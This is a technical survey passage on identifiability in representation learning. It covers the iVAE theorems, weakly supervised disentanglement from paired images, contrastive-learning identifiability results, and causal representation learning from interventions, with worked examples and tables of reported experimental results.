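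### The identifiable VAE

The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues brings the same idea to variational autoencoders. iVAE replaces the VAE's fixed distribution p(z) with one that depends on u, and learns that dependence together with the encoder and decoder. The distribution belongs to an exponential family:

p(z | u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

The k functions Tᵢ₁, …, Tᵢₖ are the sufficient statistics of variable i. They stay the same in every environment, as does Qᵢ, and only their weights λᵢⱼ(u) change. Zᵢ(u) makes the total probability 1. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the log-density is

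(μ/σ²) z − (1/(2σ²)) z² + constant

If both the mean and the variance change with u, the statistics are z and z², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), so k = 2. If the mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, z² is enough and k = 1.

The data are x = g(z) + ε, where ε is noise independent of z. There may be fewer latent variables than observed ones. Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

- **Noise.** The characteristic function of the noise (the Fourier transform of its density) is zero at most on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise qualifies.
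- **Mixing.** g is injective.
- **Statistics.** The functions Tᵢⱼ are differentiable almost everywhere. For each variable, its k statistics are linearly independent on every set of positive measure, so none of them is redundant.
- **Variation.** There are nk + 1 values u₀, u₁, …, uₙₖ for which the matrix L is invertible. Its columns are the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀), where λ(u) lists all nk weights.

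If two models then give the same distribution of x for every u, their statistics are related by

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where A is an invertible matrix, c is a constant vector, and the tildes mark the second model. This is linear identifiability of the statistics, which may be squares, and not yet of the latent variables themselves.

The proof has three steps. The first removes the noise. Adding noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the noiseless density by the characteristic function of the noise. Both models have the same noise, so dividing by this function shows that their noiseless densities are equal too. The second step takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for u₀ from the equation for each of the other nk values. The Jacobian and Qᵢ cancel, since neither depends on u, and what remains is

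Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) [λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] = Σᵢⱼ T̃ᵢⱼ(z̃ᵢ) [λ̃ᵢⱼ(u) − λ̃ᵢⱼ(u₀)] + a constant for each u

Together, these nk equations are LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b. Because L is invertible, we can solve for T(z), and the matrix multiplying T̃(z̃) is then A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ. The third step uses the assumption on the statistics to show that A is invertible.

### Counting the environments

The number nk + 1 comes from this system of equations. Two latent variables with changing means and variances have four statistics: z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂². Solving for them takes four equations, each comparing one environment with u₀, so the theorem requires five environments. Ten such variables would require 21 environments, and a data set with ten classes is enough for at most four such variables.

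The distributions of the latent variables must also change in different ways across environments. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, and that their variances change from segment to segment but always equal each other. All the columns of L are then proportional, however many segments there are. Adding more segments does not help, because the 37-degree rotation leaves the joint distribution of z₁ and z₂ unchanged in every one.

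### Removing the linear ambiguity

Whether the matrix A can still mix variables depends on what changes between environments. The table shows three cases for two Gaussian latent variables.

| What changes with u | k | Environments required | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 1 | 3 | Linear, however many environments there are |
| Variances only | 1 | 3 | Componentwise |
| Means and variances | 2 | 5 | Componentwise |

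Theorem 2 covers k ≥ 2. If the statistics are twice differentiable and g has all its second-order cross derivatives, then A cannot mix different latent variables. To see why in the Gaussian case, suppose another model used z̃₁ = z₁ + z₂. Its statistics would include z̃₁² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², which contains the product z₁z₂. No weighted sum of z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂² gives that product, so this model would violate Theorem 1.

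Theorem 3 covers k = 1 and requires g to have continuous partial derivatives and the statistic to be non-monotonic, such as z². Suppose there are two latent variables and a rival representation has z̃₁² = z₁² + z₂². The points where z̃₁ = 0 should form a curve, as they do for any smooth coordinate, but z₁² + z₂² is zero only at the origin. The rival coordinate can therefore depend on only one of the original variables.

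Gaussians that differ only in their means do not meet this condition, because their statistic is z itself, which is monotonic. Proposition 1 shows that the linear ambiguity cannot be removed in this case. If an environment has means (3, 0) and both variances are 1, a 37-degree rotation produces independent Gaussians with means (2.4, 1.8) and variances of 1. A rival model can use the rotated means in every environment and undo the rotation in its decoder, so adding more classes does not help if they differ only in their means.

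### Testing iVAE

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated data with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. They drew the variances of the Gaussian latent variables at random for every segment, so the variation condition held by design, and mixed the variables with a four-layer network. With five latent variables and five observed ones, iVAE reached an MCC above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the variables. iVAE's advantage grew as the number of latent variables increased from two to five. The baselines did not receive the segment labels, so the comparison shows that the labels help but doesn't show whether iVAE uses them better than other methods could.

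Time-contrastive learning also uses the labels, and iVAE was only slightly better on the same kind of data. The gap was much larger when the mean of one observed variable differed strongly between segments. A classifier could then recognise the segment from that variable alone, so time-contrastive learning classified segments accurately without separating the latent variables. iVAE still recovered them because it has to model the whole distribution of the data.

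The real-data test used functional MRI scans of one man on 84 successive days, with each day as a segment. The team wanted to determine which of six brain regions in and around the hippocampus influence which others. They recovered latent disturbances with iVAE, then used independence tests to infer the direction of causation. Two of the inferred connections were anatomically impossible as direct links, but both matched indirect effects. Time-contrastive learning also produced impossible connections, and indirect effects did not explain those. This is weak evidence of identification because it relies on anatomical plausibility rather than known latent variables.

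The published paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete observations, such as binary pixels, but a corrigendum withdrew this claim after the team found an error in the proof. A map from continuous latent variables to discrete data cannot be injective, so the theorem's second assumption fails. In a simulation with 100 discrete observed variables and ten latent ones, iVAE still did better than an ordinary VAE, and the team suspects that a different proof may exist.

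Training can also fail when the theorem applies. The guarantee for iVAE assumes infinite data, a perfectly optimised objective and an encoder flexible enough to represent the true distribution of z given x and u. *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (Kim, Liu and Wei, 2022) describes posterior collapse, a failure in which the representation contains too little information about the observations, and changes the training objective to prevent it.

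### Labels that vary too little

Real labels may not change the distribution of every concept. If lighting has the same distribution in photographs of cats and dogs, the weights for lighting are equal in both classes, so L has a row of zeros and is not invertible. Researchers also cannot check the condition directly, because L describes unobserved latent variables.

Khemakhem and colleagues reply that the condition holds with probability 1 if the weights are drawn independently at random. But L could still be almost singular, in which case small errors in the estimated densities become large errors in the statistics. People also choose class labels for their own purposes, so there is little reason to expect every concept to change independently.

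For a model with linear mixing, *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* proposes two heuristics for checking indirectly, from the observed data, whether the environments vary enough. Its results also suggest that a theorem can greatly overstate how many environments are needed. The theorem requires 715 environments to identify ten latent variables, but the method recovered them almost perfectly from ten environments. That count is for a different model from iVAE's. The requirement also depends on the goal. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) shows that as few as two auxiliary environments may be enough to determine a causal graph when the latent sources are Gaussian.

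The assumption of conditional independence can also fail. In the same linear simulations, iVAE's score fell from 0.91 when the latent variables were independent to 0.73 when many of them influenced one another. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* introduces a method whose score stayed at 0.99 or above. The method allows any dependence between the latent variables, but it requires linear mixing and environments that differ only in the scale of each variable. The simulated data met these requirements.

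### Partial recovery and unseen attributes

What can we still recover when the labels vary only some of the concepts? Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, address this with a framework that includes iVAE and several other models. An observed attribute a, which plays the role of u, selects a setting called a modulator. The modulator determines the distribution of the concepts z, and the concepts produce the data. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

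log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀)

which is the difference between environments from the earlier proofs, now written for the concepts. As in Squires and Ravikumar's recipe, two models that agree on the data for all observed attributes differ by a transformation of the concepts, which here must also preserve every observed attribute potential.

In the main example, p(z | a) is proportional to q(z) exp(m(a)·z), where q is a fixed positive function and the vector m(a) depends on the attribute a. The concepts need not be independent given a. If the differences m(a) − m(a₀) span the whole concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an invertible linear map and a constant. If they span only part of it, the same holds for the projection of z onto that part. For the disc, if the attributes change the two position entries of m but never the brightness entry, the two positions are still recoverable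 up to a linear map, but brightness may remain undetermined.

Yi and colleagues also ask when two models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on a new one. The models need not agree if m can be any function, because m can then take any value at the new attribute while staying the same at every observed one. This changes the prediction for the new attribute without affecting the fit.

Some structure has to connect new attributes to observed ones. One sufficient condition is that the attribute potentials depend linearly on a fixed numerical description of the attributes, apart from a normalising constant. Agreement then extends to any attribute whose description is a weighted sum of observed descriptions, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose we describe combinations of two drugs by (0, 0) for neither, (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for both. Since (1, 1)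 = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0), data collected with neither drug and with each drug alone determine the distribution for both together.

This assumes that the drugs do not interact in their effect on the log-density of the concepts. If they interact only in pairs, data on untreated cases, each drug alone, and each pair are enough to determine all larger combinations. With ten drugs, 56 observed conditions would determine all 1,024. A representation can support predictions about new conditions even when its coordinates remain ambiguous, because the models do not have to agree on the concepts.

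The theory requires the same concept values to be possible under every attribute, although their probabilities may differ. This excludes experiments that fix a concept at a single value.

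## Pairs of observations that share some factors

Class labels and time segments sort examples into groups with different distributions. Pairs provide more specific information, namely that two particular observations share some factors. A pair can be two consecutive video frames, a photograph and an altered copy, observations of a system before and after an intervention, or a language model's activations on two sentences that differ in one concept.

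Unlike single images, pairs can rule out the entangled coordinates of the disc. If two paired images differ only in brightness, only one coordinate should change, but both entangled coordinates change.

### Isolating factors by intersection

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their model generates each pair in three steps:

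1. Draw d independent factors z and produce the first image, x₁ = g(z).
2. Choose a random set S of d − k factors that the images will share.
3. Redraw the other k factors and produce the second image with the same g.

The learner sees the two images but not z or S. Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

- Each factor has a continuous distribution, and redrawing uses the same distribution.
- g is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
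- k is fixed and known.
- For every factor i, two independent draws of the shared set satisfy P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0.

Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs then identifies the factors componentwise.

To see why, let T be the learned coordinates that stay the same in pairs with shared set S. A coordinate in T cannot depend on a factor outside S, because redrawing that factor would change the coordinate. The same holds for another shared set S′ and its coordinates T′. A coordinate in both T and T′ can therefore depend only on factors in both S and S′. If S and S′ have just one factor in common, the coordinate carries that factor alone. (Such a coordinate must exist. Because the encoder is invertible, T and T′ together cannot contain more coordinates than S and S′ together contain factors, so T and T′ must overlap.)

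For the disc with k = 1, each pair changes one factor and shares two. Combining two kinds of pair isolates each factor:

| Factor that changes in each kind of pair | Shared sets | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness; vertical position | {horizontal, vertical}; {horizontal, brightness} | Horizontal position |
| Brightness; horizontal position | {horizontal, vertical}; {vertical, brightness} | Vertical position |
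| Vertical position; horizontal position | {horizontal, brightness}; {vertical, brightness} | Brightness |

If brightness instead stayed the same within every pair and both positions were redrawn, the pairs would isolate only brightness. A rival model could still entangle the two positions.

Two sets of d − k factors overlap in at least d − 2k factors, so the intersection condition, which requires an overlap of one, can hold only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. With seven factors, at least three must change in every pair. Pairs that differ in a single factor satisfy the condition only if there are at most three factors. The same reasoning applies to intersections of more than two sets, which can isolate factors when k is smaller.

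### Guessing what a pair shares

In practice, k is usually unknown and varies from pair to pair. The Ada-GVAE of Locatello and colleagues, a modified β-VAE, estimates which coordinates are shared during training. It computes the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images at each coordinate, then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. It treats coordinates below the threshold as shared and replaces their two distributions with the average. The decoder must then reconstruct both images using the averaged distributions for those coordinates.

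If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.0, for example, the threshold is 2.05 and the first two coordinates count as shared. The rule can miss a small change that accompanies a large one. With divergences of 0, 1 and 4, the threshold is 2, so the middle coordinate counts as shared even if its factor changed slightly. The paper acknowledges that this heuristic has no formal guarantee on arbitrary data.

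They tested it on five data sets with known factors, and a random number of factors changed in each pair. The table compares median scores on DCI Disentanglement, which measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor. The baseline is the best of the six unsupervised methods from the earlier 12,600-model study.

| Data set | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
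| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robotic arm) | 28.7% | 40.1% |

Pairs also made it possible to choose between networks without labels, because those with a lower reconstruction error now tended to be better disentangled.

Ada-GVAE did best when only one factor changed, and its scores fell as more factors changed. On dSprites, which has five factors, this best case does not meet the theorem's condition. Specifying which factor had changed generally improved a related algorithm's results if only that factor had changed, but worsened them if others had changed too. The experiments used only pairs created by resampling known factors, so they do not show how often naturally occurring pairs meet the assumptions.

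### Consistency and restrictiveness

What if we know which factor a pair shares? Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, answer this by splitting disentanglement into two properties. Suppose the learned coordinate ẑ₁ should represent brightness:

- ẑ₁ is *consistent* with brightness if fixing ẑ₁ fixes the brightness, whatever the other coordinates do.
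- ẑ₁ is *restricted* to brightness if changing ẑ₁ alone changes nothing except the brightness.

Disentanglement requires a coordinate to be both consistent and restricted. A coordinate that sets the brightness but also moves the disc is consistent but not restricted. A coordinate that changes only the brightness is restricted, but it is not consistent if another coordinate also changes the brightness.

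Formally, let I be a set of coordinates, ĝ the learned decoder and e\* the true encoder, which reads the true factors off an image. Consistency, C(I), requires

E ‖e\*_I(ĝ(ẑ_I, ẑ_rest)) − e\*_I(ĝ(ẑ_I, ẑ′_rest))‖² = 0

where ẑ_rest and ẑ′_rest are two independent draws of the other coordinates given ẑ_I. Restrictiveness, R(I), is the same as consistency of all the coordinates outside I. This leads to a set of rules that Shu and colleagues call a calculus. C(I) and C(J) together imply C(I ∪ J) and C(I ∩ J), and the same is true of R. If every single coordinate is consistent, or every one is restricted, then the whole representation is disentangled. The factors may depend on one another, but some of the rules require that one can move between any two possible settings by steps that change only I or only J.

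A model that reproduces the distribution of the supervised data has these guarantees:

| Supervision for factor i | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| A label for factor i on each image | Consistency |
| Share pairing: only factor i is the same in both images | Consistency |
| Rank pairing: which image has the higher value of factor i | Consistency |
| Change pairing: only factor i differs | Restrictiveness |

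Even perfect labels for a factor do not guarantee restrictiveness. In one counterexample, the labeled factor is an angle, and the other two factors give the position of a point in a circular region, with every position equally likely. An alternative model rotates the point's position by the angle. The joint distribution of images and labels stays the same, but changing the angle coordinate also moves the point.

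Shu and colleagues tested these predictions on Shapes3D, whose six factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and viewing angle. They trained 864 generative adversarial networks (GANs), each with supervision aimed at one factor, and measured consistency or restrictiveness for all six. The theory predicts the highest scores for the supervised factor. Some networks received two kinds of pair, with only one factor changing in both kinds, and the calculus predicts restrictiveness for that factor. This held in five of six cases. The team traced the exception to an architectural setting that kept the GAN from matching the data distribution.

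Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the 864 networks, although the supervision guaranteed only one of them. The correlation must therefore come from the networks' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues believe the correlation has misled researchers into thinking that labels or share pairing for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

### Contrastive learning

The methods above learn to generate images. Contrastive learning trains only an encoder, by teaching it to recognise which observations belong together. Each image x has a partner x̃, called its positive, and M negatives x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻, which are random images from the data set. The usual loss is called InfoNCE:

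L(f) = E[ −log ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(f(x)·f(xⱼ⁻)/τ)) ) ]

The encoder's outputs usually have length 1, so the dot product measures how similar their directions are. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true partner among the M + 1 candidates. If there is one negative, τ = 0.5, and the similarities are 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for the negative, this probability is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18.

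Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss can recover the latent variables up to a rigid transformation. They assume that:

- The latent vectors are uniformly distributed on a unit sphere.
- The partner of z has the von Mises–Fisher density p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z̃), which is highest at z and falls off equally in all directions. A larger κ means closer partners.
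- g is injective, and the encoder is differentiable and flexible enough to match this density.
- The number of negatives tends to infinity.

The argument has three steps. Let h = f∘g map the true latent vector to the learned one.

First, as M grows, the loss approaches the average cross-entropy between p(z̃ | z) and the model's density q(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), plus terms that do not depend on the encoder. The cross-entropy is lowest only when q = p.

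Next, matching the densities means matching their exponents. If the outputs have length √(τκ), which the encoder can learn, then

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃

After rescaling, h therefore preserves every dot product. It also preserves distances, since ‖z − z̃‖² = 2 − 2z·z̃ on the unit sphere.

Finally, because h preserves dot products, it sends perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_d to another set of perpendicular unit vectors. h(z) has the same coordinates along the new vectors as z has along the old ones. So h(z) = Az, where A is a rotation or reflection, up to scale.

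This is a strong form of linear identifiability, and using a different distance can remove even the rotation. Zimmermann and colleagues also consider latent variables that are uniform in a box, or another convex region, with partners whose density falls off as exp(−δ(z, z̃)) for a distance δ. If the loss uses the same distance, recovery is again linear, up to an added constant. If δ is the sum of absolute differences, only reordering, sign flips and rescaling remain. A 45-degree rotation changes this distance, since it moves the point (1, 0), at distance 1 from the origin, to (0.71, 0.71), at distance 1.41. Rotation does not change Euclidean distance.

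Later papers extend linear recovery beyond contrastive losses. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves it for nonlinear canonical correlation analysis, which trains encoders to maximize the correlation between their outputs for two views. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) drops the requirement that the latent variables be uniform. Its theorem requires a model to match only the conditional distribution used for prediction, such as the distribution of the next state given earlier states.

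### Tests on rendered images and video

Zimmermann and colleagues created 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of an object under a spotlight. Ten latent variables control the object's position and rotation, the colours of the object and ground, and the spotlight's position and colour. The true latent values are uniformly distributed in a box. The table shows the results when the training setup did not match this distribution or its box-shaped space.

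| How partners vary | Encoder's output space | Density assumed by the loss | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Box | Normal | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Laplace | Box | Normal | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Normal | Unbounded | Normal | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Normal | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | von Mises–Fisher | 45.5% | 46.3% |

Assuming the wrong density for partners made little difference, but assuming the wrong latent space mattered a lot. With an unbounded output space, linear recovery stayed nearly perfect while the MCC fell to 55%, as expected if the encoder finds the latent variables up to a rotation. The theorem doesn't guarantee the high MCC in the first row, because it allows rotations for normal densities. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the straight sides of the box align the axes. The last row, which uses the standard setup for photographs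 with spherical outputs and augmented copies as partners, has the lowest R².

In simulations with ten latent variables, linear recovery also worked for many non-uniform latent distributions. It became much less accurate once the latent vectors as a whole were more concentrated than the positive partners of a given vector, because positives and negatives then look alike.

Nearby video frames form natural pairs, so the team used frames from KITTI Masks, which contains outlines of pedestrians in street videos. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, an encoder with unbounded outputs reached an MCC of 77% with a Laplace density and 58% with a normal one. The Laplace density fits better because most factors hardly change between nearby frames while a few change a lot.

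### Content that augmentation leaves unchanged

An augmentation, such as cropping a photograph or distorting its colours, is designed to leave some properties unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the latent variables into content c, which is the same in both views, and style s, which may change. Content and style can depend on each other, and content may cause style.

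Their main theorem uses an encoder with n_c outputs between 0 and 1, where n_c is the number of content variables. Training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

The first term pushes the outputs for the two views to match. H is the entropy of the outputs and is highest when they are uniformly distributed. With many negative examples, InfoNCE approximates a combination of these two goals. The theorem assumes that g is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and that the latent density is smooth and positive almost everywhere. It also assumes that each style variable has a positive probability of changing and that small changes in every direction are possible.

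The Darmois construction turns any continuous variables into independent uniform ones. Applying it to the content gives an encoder that achieves the best values of both terms at once, so every optimal encoder must give identical outputs for both views. If an output depended on style anywhere, some style changes would make the two views' outputs differ, so the outputs depend only on content. Because the outputs are also uniformly distributed over all n_c dimensions, the encoder cannot discard any content. Therefore ĉ = h(c) for some invertible h, which is block identifiability.

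The individual content variables remain ambiguous. Applying the entangling function from the impossibility theorem to the outputs does not change the loss, because the outputs stay uniform and the two views still agree.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, nonlinear regression recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.98. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and every style variable changed, but 0.80 when style depended on content. Content alone can predict style when the two are dependent, so the 0.80 does not necessarily mean that the encoder failed to remove style.

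### Where ordinary augmentations break the assumptions

von Kügelgen and colleagues then tested real augmentations on Causal3DIdent, a version of 3DIdent with seven types of object and dependent latent variables. They compared augmentations with direct changes to the latent variables. The table gives accuracy for object type and R² for the other columns.

| How the two views differ | Object type | Object position | Background colour |
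|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Direct changes to positions and colours | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour but predicted object type only at chance level. Adding colour distortion raised object-type accuracy to 100%. This gain does not fit a simple division into content and style, since another augmentation can only reduce the set of properties that stay the same across views. A likely explanation is that small crops often remove most of the object, leaving background colour as an easy way to match the views, and colour distortion removes this shortcut. The encoder also kept much of the object's position, although cropping is supposed to change it.

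Augmentations also change some properties more than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, allow for this by giving each latent variable its own concentration Λᵢᵢ:

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Λᵢᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ)²)

The AnInfoNCE loss learns an encoder along with each latent variable's concentration, which is higher when the variable changes less between paired observations. At the optimum, the encoder can mix only latent variables with equal concentrations, so it helps to separate concepts if they change by different amounts. On digit images generated from ten latent variables with different concentrations, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

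On photographs, AnInfoNCE kept more information about style but classified objects less accurately. Rusak and colleagues measured style information by predicting which augmentations an image had received, a task on which random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Data set | Loss | Predicting augmentations | Classifying objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
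| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

The team attributes this trade-off mainly to the augmentations. When they mapped augmented digits into the latent space of a VAE, the partners did not follow the assumed distribution and sometimes formed two separate clusters. On Causal3DIdent, changing the latent variables directly removed the trade-off. Models trained with either loss classified objects perfectly, and AnInfoNCE had a nonlinear R² of 0.94, compared with 0.24 for the other loss. But its linear R² was only 0.38, although the theorem predicts a linear relationship.

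Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) show in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that the distance-preserving solution is no longer optimal when an augmentation never changes some of the latent variables. Their *diversity condition* requires that, for almost every z, partners can fall in any region of latent space that has positive probability. If partners always share a part u of z = (u, v), the condition fails, and slightly shrinking v relative to u lowers the InfoNCE loss. Partners differ only in v, so shrinking it brings them closer together. It also makes the representations less evenly spread, but for a small enough change this raises the loss by less than the closer match lowers it.

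This result is compatible with block identifiability, which concerns only the unchanged variables and does not involve distances. In simulations on a sphere with five mixing functions, a general-purpose encoder had an R² of at least 0.99 when the diversity condition held. When partners always shared one latent coordinate, the R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. Drawing negatives that shared the same coordinate raised the four low scores to between 0.60 and 0.65. Encoders designed to invert each mixing function reached at least 0.88 on the four functions for which the team could build them, but designing them requires knowing how the latent variables produce the data.

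## Interventions on causally related latent variables

The theorems for time segments and class labels assume that the concepts are independent within each environment. This assumption often fails because concepts cause one another. If a lamp hangs above the screen, raising the disc also makes it brighter, so height and brightness stay dependent in every environment where the lamp is on.

When latent variables are causally related, a method that searches for independent coordinates has the wrong target. Let V₁ be the disc's height and V₂ its brightness, with V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise independent of V₁. V₁ and U₂ can generate the same pictures as V₁ and V₂, so the method may return U₂, the part of brightness that height doesn't explain, instead of V₂. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*,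 call this the "spurious ICA solution".

Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables together with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the graph has no cycles. The density of the latent variables is then a product with one factor, or mechanism, per variable:

p(v) = Πᵢ p(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

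This goal is stronger than disentanglement. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the effects of changing a factor should also spread along the arrows of the causal graph.

An intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables, called its targets. It leaves the other mechanisms and the mixing function unchanged, so it creates a new environment that differs from the old one in a known way.

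### What an intervention exposes

Three kinds of intervention on brightness differ in what happens to the arrow from height:

- A **soft** intervention changes how brightness arises but may keep its dependence on height, as when the lamp starts to flicker.
- A **perfect** (or hard) intervention draws the brightness at random, without regard to height.
- A **do** intervention is a perfect intervention that fixes the brightness at one value.

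Now suppose a candidate representation gets the height right but replaces V₂ by V₂ + cV₁. Its decoder can subtract cV₁ again, so it reproduces every picture. If V₁ and U₂ are standard Gaussians, the covariance between the candidate's two coordinates is as follows:

| Environment | How brightness arises | Covariance of V₁ and V₂ + cV₁ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | V₁ + U₂ | 1 + c |
| Soft intervention | V₁ + 2U₂ | 1 + c |
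| Perfect intervention | A new variable, independent of V₁ | c |

Any value of c is acceptable in the first two rows, because the causal model allows height to affect brightness. After a perfect intervention on the second coordinate, the model requires the two coordinates to be independent, so c must be 0. The spurious ICA solution has c = −1. Its coordinates are independent in the first two environments but have a covariance of −1 after the perfect intervention.

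Soft interventions may not determine which of two latent variables causes the other. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, give an example in which one intervention adds 1 to V₁ and another adds 1 to U₂. A rival model replaces V₁ with W = V₂ − V₁ and treats W as the cause of V₂. In this model, the first intervention targets V₂ and the second targets W. The rival model matches all three data distributions but reverses the causal order of the two intervention targets. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, this means that when an intervention affects a downstream variable, adding multiples of other variables to it must not cancel the effect. The example violates this assumption because V₂ − V₁ does not respond to the change in V₁.

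### How score differences reveal the target

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem for linear mixing when the learner does not know which variable each intervention targets. It uses the score, the gradient of the log-density, which has one coordinate per variable.

The logarithm turns the product of mechanisms into a sum. An intervention on vᵢ changes only the term log p(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), so the score can change only in the coordinates of vᵢ and its parents.

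For the disc, log p(v) = −v₁²/2 − (v₂ − v₁)²/2, plus a constant. Suppose environment A raises the variance of the height from 1 to 4, and environment B makes brightness a standard Gaussian that is independent of height. Subtracting the score without an intervention from the score in each environment gives:

| | Environment A (target V₁) | Environment B (target V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the first coordinate | 0.75v₁ | v₁ − v₂ |
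| Change in the second coordinate | 0 | −v₁ |

Environment A changes only one coordinate, so its target has no parents. Environment B changes both, so its target has the other variable as a parent. The position of the zero therefore determines the targets and the direction of the arrow.

An observer cannot see these latent scores but can estimate the score of the data x in each environment. If x = Tz, then the latent score is Tᵀ times the score of x. The same formula works for any candidate matrix, so the observer can fill in the table for each candidate and count the nonzero entries. The table for the true representation has three nonzero entries.

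A candidate with coordinates V₁ + dV₂ and V₂ mixes the effect into the cause. The second coordinate of its score is the true score's second coordinate minus d times the true score's first. This coordinate changes by −0.75dv₁ in environment A, so all four entries are nonzero and the observer can reject the candidate.

The candidate that mixes the cause into the effect, with coordinates V₁ and V₂ + cV₁, is harder to rule out. Its score differs from the true score only in the first coordinate, where the changes are 0.75v₁ and (1 + c)v₁ − v₂, so the count is still three. Minimising the count therefore recovers the graph but does not determine c. If the interventions are perfect, the algorithm adds a test of independence in environment B, which gives c = 0. If they are soft, a learned variable may still contain any of its parents that are also parents of all its children.

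The argument fails if some linear combination of the changing coordinates does not change. This happens in linear causal models when a variable has two or more parents, but not in sufficiently nonlinear models. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam, 2024) shows that if the mixing is linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough to identify the variables in any causal model. With general mixing, two per variable are enough, even if the learner doesn't know which two share a target.

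### How many interventions are enough

A do intervention is easy to detect because its target stops varying. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that the true and learned decoders are polynomials of the same degree, which already reduces the ambiguity to a linear map and a constant. For example, with one true latent variable z, its learned counterpart ẑ, and quadratic decoders, both ẑ and ẑ² must be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must have degree one.

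Training then requires one learned coordinate to be constant throughout the interventional data. This coordinate is a weighted sum of the true variables, plus a constant. It would vary if any variable other than the target had a nonzero weight, so it depends only on the target and recovers it up to shift and scale. The theorem needs no assumption about the causal graph, but the other variables must be free to vary in every direction. It also needs many observed variables, at least 286 for ten latent variables and a polynomial of degree three. If the mixing is smooth but not polynomial, recovery is only approximate and requires many do interventions on each variable, at different values.

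von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth mixing with a smooth inverse, and any smooth causal mechanisms. Their theorem for two variables requires data without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable, with unknown targets. If a rival model assigns the interventions to the right variables, dividing the densities of two environments cancels everything except the mechanism that changed, and the coordinates cannot mix. If the rival swaps the targets, mixing is possible for distributions that happen to be finely tuned to one another. A "genericity condition" excludes these.

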